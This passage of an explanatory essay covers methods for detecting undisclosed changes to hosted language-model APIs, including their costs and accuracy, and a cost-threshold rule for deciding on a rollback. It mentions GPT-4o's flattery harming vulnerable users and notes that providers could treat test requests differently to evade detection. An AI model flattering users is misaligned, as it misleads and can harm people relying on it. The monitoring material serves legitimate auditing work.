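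With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% to known alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision, and a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much less sensitive to very small losses of precision. In the audit, 11 of 31 services failed, and testing a service cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts. At the audit's error rate of 1%, chance alone would produce less than one failure on average. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, though according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

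A failed test does not show that the service is worse, because the distance D correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on programming problems. Passing does not prove that the service is faithful either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

Testing every hour this way is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper method. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and uses the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, which some services return. These values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method averages each token's value over many requests in each of two periods, then calculates the average gap between the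 periods.

Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. A higher AUC in the table means the method is better at telling altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Token probabilities** | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| **100 algebra questions** | 0.88 | $332 |
| **Gao and colleagues' test** | 0.67 | $146 |

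Gao and colleagues' test did badly partly because many of these alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on 189 real services, checking them hourly over more than four months, though most for only part of that time. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would give over 400 false alarms per service each year, so they reported a change only when the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two did not reply and two would not share details.

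These changes are rare enough to help check a suspicion. At the observed rate of 0.86 per service per year, the chance of one in any particular week is under 2%. If the claims handler had written down "the first week of May" and a monitor then showed a change in that week, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

Only 23% of the services that answered returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to manage without them. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model still gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a small change to the weights can make one of them win every time. The method keeps five such prompts and periodically sends each of them three times. If the ties were perfect and nothing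 had changed, all five prompts would give three identical answers only about once in 1,000 checks:

(2 × 0.5³)⁵ ≈ 0.001

On a similar benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Suitable prompts existed for up to 78% of 131 services. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the method found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes: Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method doesn't work cheaply when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

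Neither of the two cheaper methods identifies the cause of a change or shows whether quality fell. A provider could also recognize the test requests and treat them differently. Both methods would miss some important faults. The routing error in early August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a test that sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, and its average would barely have changed. The Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the harness, which a request sent directly to the model does not use.

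### Acting on a probability

A real fault does harm while the tests are running, so an operator may have to act before knowing the answer. Let p be the probability of a fault, C the cost of acting when there is none, and M the harm from a real fault that acting would have prevented. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × M. Acting is therefore better when

p > C / (C + M)

Doctors have used this rule since around 1980 to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). This is the same formula, where M is the benefit of treating a sick patient and C is the harm of treating a healthy one.

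In the opening example, a tester objected, the system passed a weak evaluation, and the probability of a fault was about 13%. Even though a fault was unlikely, a rollback would be justified if M were more than about 6.5 times C.

There is often a third choice. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, the medical version has two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor does nothing. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without further testing, and in between the doctor tests first. Suppose that a needless rollback would cost the insurer $2,000, that another week of a real fault would cost $10,000, and that a $300 test catches 95% of faults, wrongly fails 5% of healthy versions and gives a result the same day. The average costs are then roughly:

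- rolling back now: 0.87 × 2,000 = $1,740
- doing nothing: 0.13 × 10,000 = $1,300
- testing first: 300 + 0.13 × 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.87 × 0.05 × 2,000 ≈ $450

Testing first is clearly best. But if the result took a week, most of the harm would happen before it arrived, and the insurer would have to choose between the first two options.

The rule works only if people estimate p honestly. At Tyler, a few weeks without the machine would have done far less harm than a patient's death, so even a 2% chance of a lethal fault should have kept it out of service. The center restarted it because the staff thought there was almost no chance of such a fault. Hager said that he had asked AECL about other overdoses and that its staff knew of none, though Leveson and Turner point out that the company was surely aware of an accident in Hamilton seven months earlier.

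### Cheap steps and the authority to stop

A company can often reduce the harm a fault would do instead of arguing about how likely the fault is. It can warn users, let them choose the old version, or switch off a single feature. Returning a random half of users to the old version protects those users and also provides a fair comparison. At Tyler, the treatment room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken on the day of the first accident, so the operator did not know the patient was in trouble when she pressed the key to continue. Fixing both would have cost little. By the second accident the intercom worked, and she heard the patient moaning and went straight in.

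A rollback can be risky, because the old version may lack security fixes. If the old version has a milder form of the same fault, as GPT-4o's did, M is also smaller, because rolling back prevents only part of the harm.

Someone also needs the authority to act. Hager could stop the Therac-25 without first convincing AECL, whose engineers had believed an overdose was impossible. An AI company could give a few experienced testers a similar power to delay a release for, say, two days, and leave longer delays to senior managers. The testers' bonuses and promotions should not depend on the launch, and they should have to state a reason that others can test.

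This power would delay some releases unnecessarily. The tester in the opening example would object in about nine weeks of the year and be right in one or two of them. With weekly releases, two-day holds would add 18 days of delay a year, mostly for false alarms. That may be acceptable for a model with hundreds of millions of users but not for an internal tool. Recording the outcome of every hold would show whether a tester's objections deserve this much weight. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks this information.

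### When nobody can measure the costs

An obvious objection to the rule is that operators rarely know C and M. Nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm GPT-4o's flattery did to a user in a mental health crisis, or on what others would have lost if OpenAI had delayed an improvement in mathematics. If operators invent these values, the formula may only make a guess look scientific.

This is a serious objection, but people who decide without the formula still weigh the same harms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors usually weigh them intuitively. They may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

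The rule also needs only the ratio of M to C, often only roughly. At a 13% chance of a fault, the company can ask whether it would accept six or seven needless rollbacks to avoid leaving one real fault in place. If its staff put the ratio between 20 and 200, the threshold is at most 5% and they should act. If their estimates range from 3 to 12, the threshold could be anything from 8% to 25%. That range includes 13%, so the rule gives no clear answer, and a less disruptive step or a better test is more useful than further argument about the ratio.

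A harder problem is that the company pays for a needless delay, while most of the harm from a missed fault may fall on its users. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high. Including a representative of users in the decision would help. Writing down the estimates of p, C and M beforehand would also help, because the company could then compare them with what happened.
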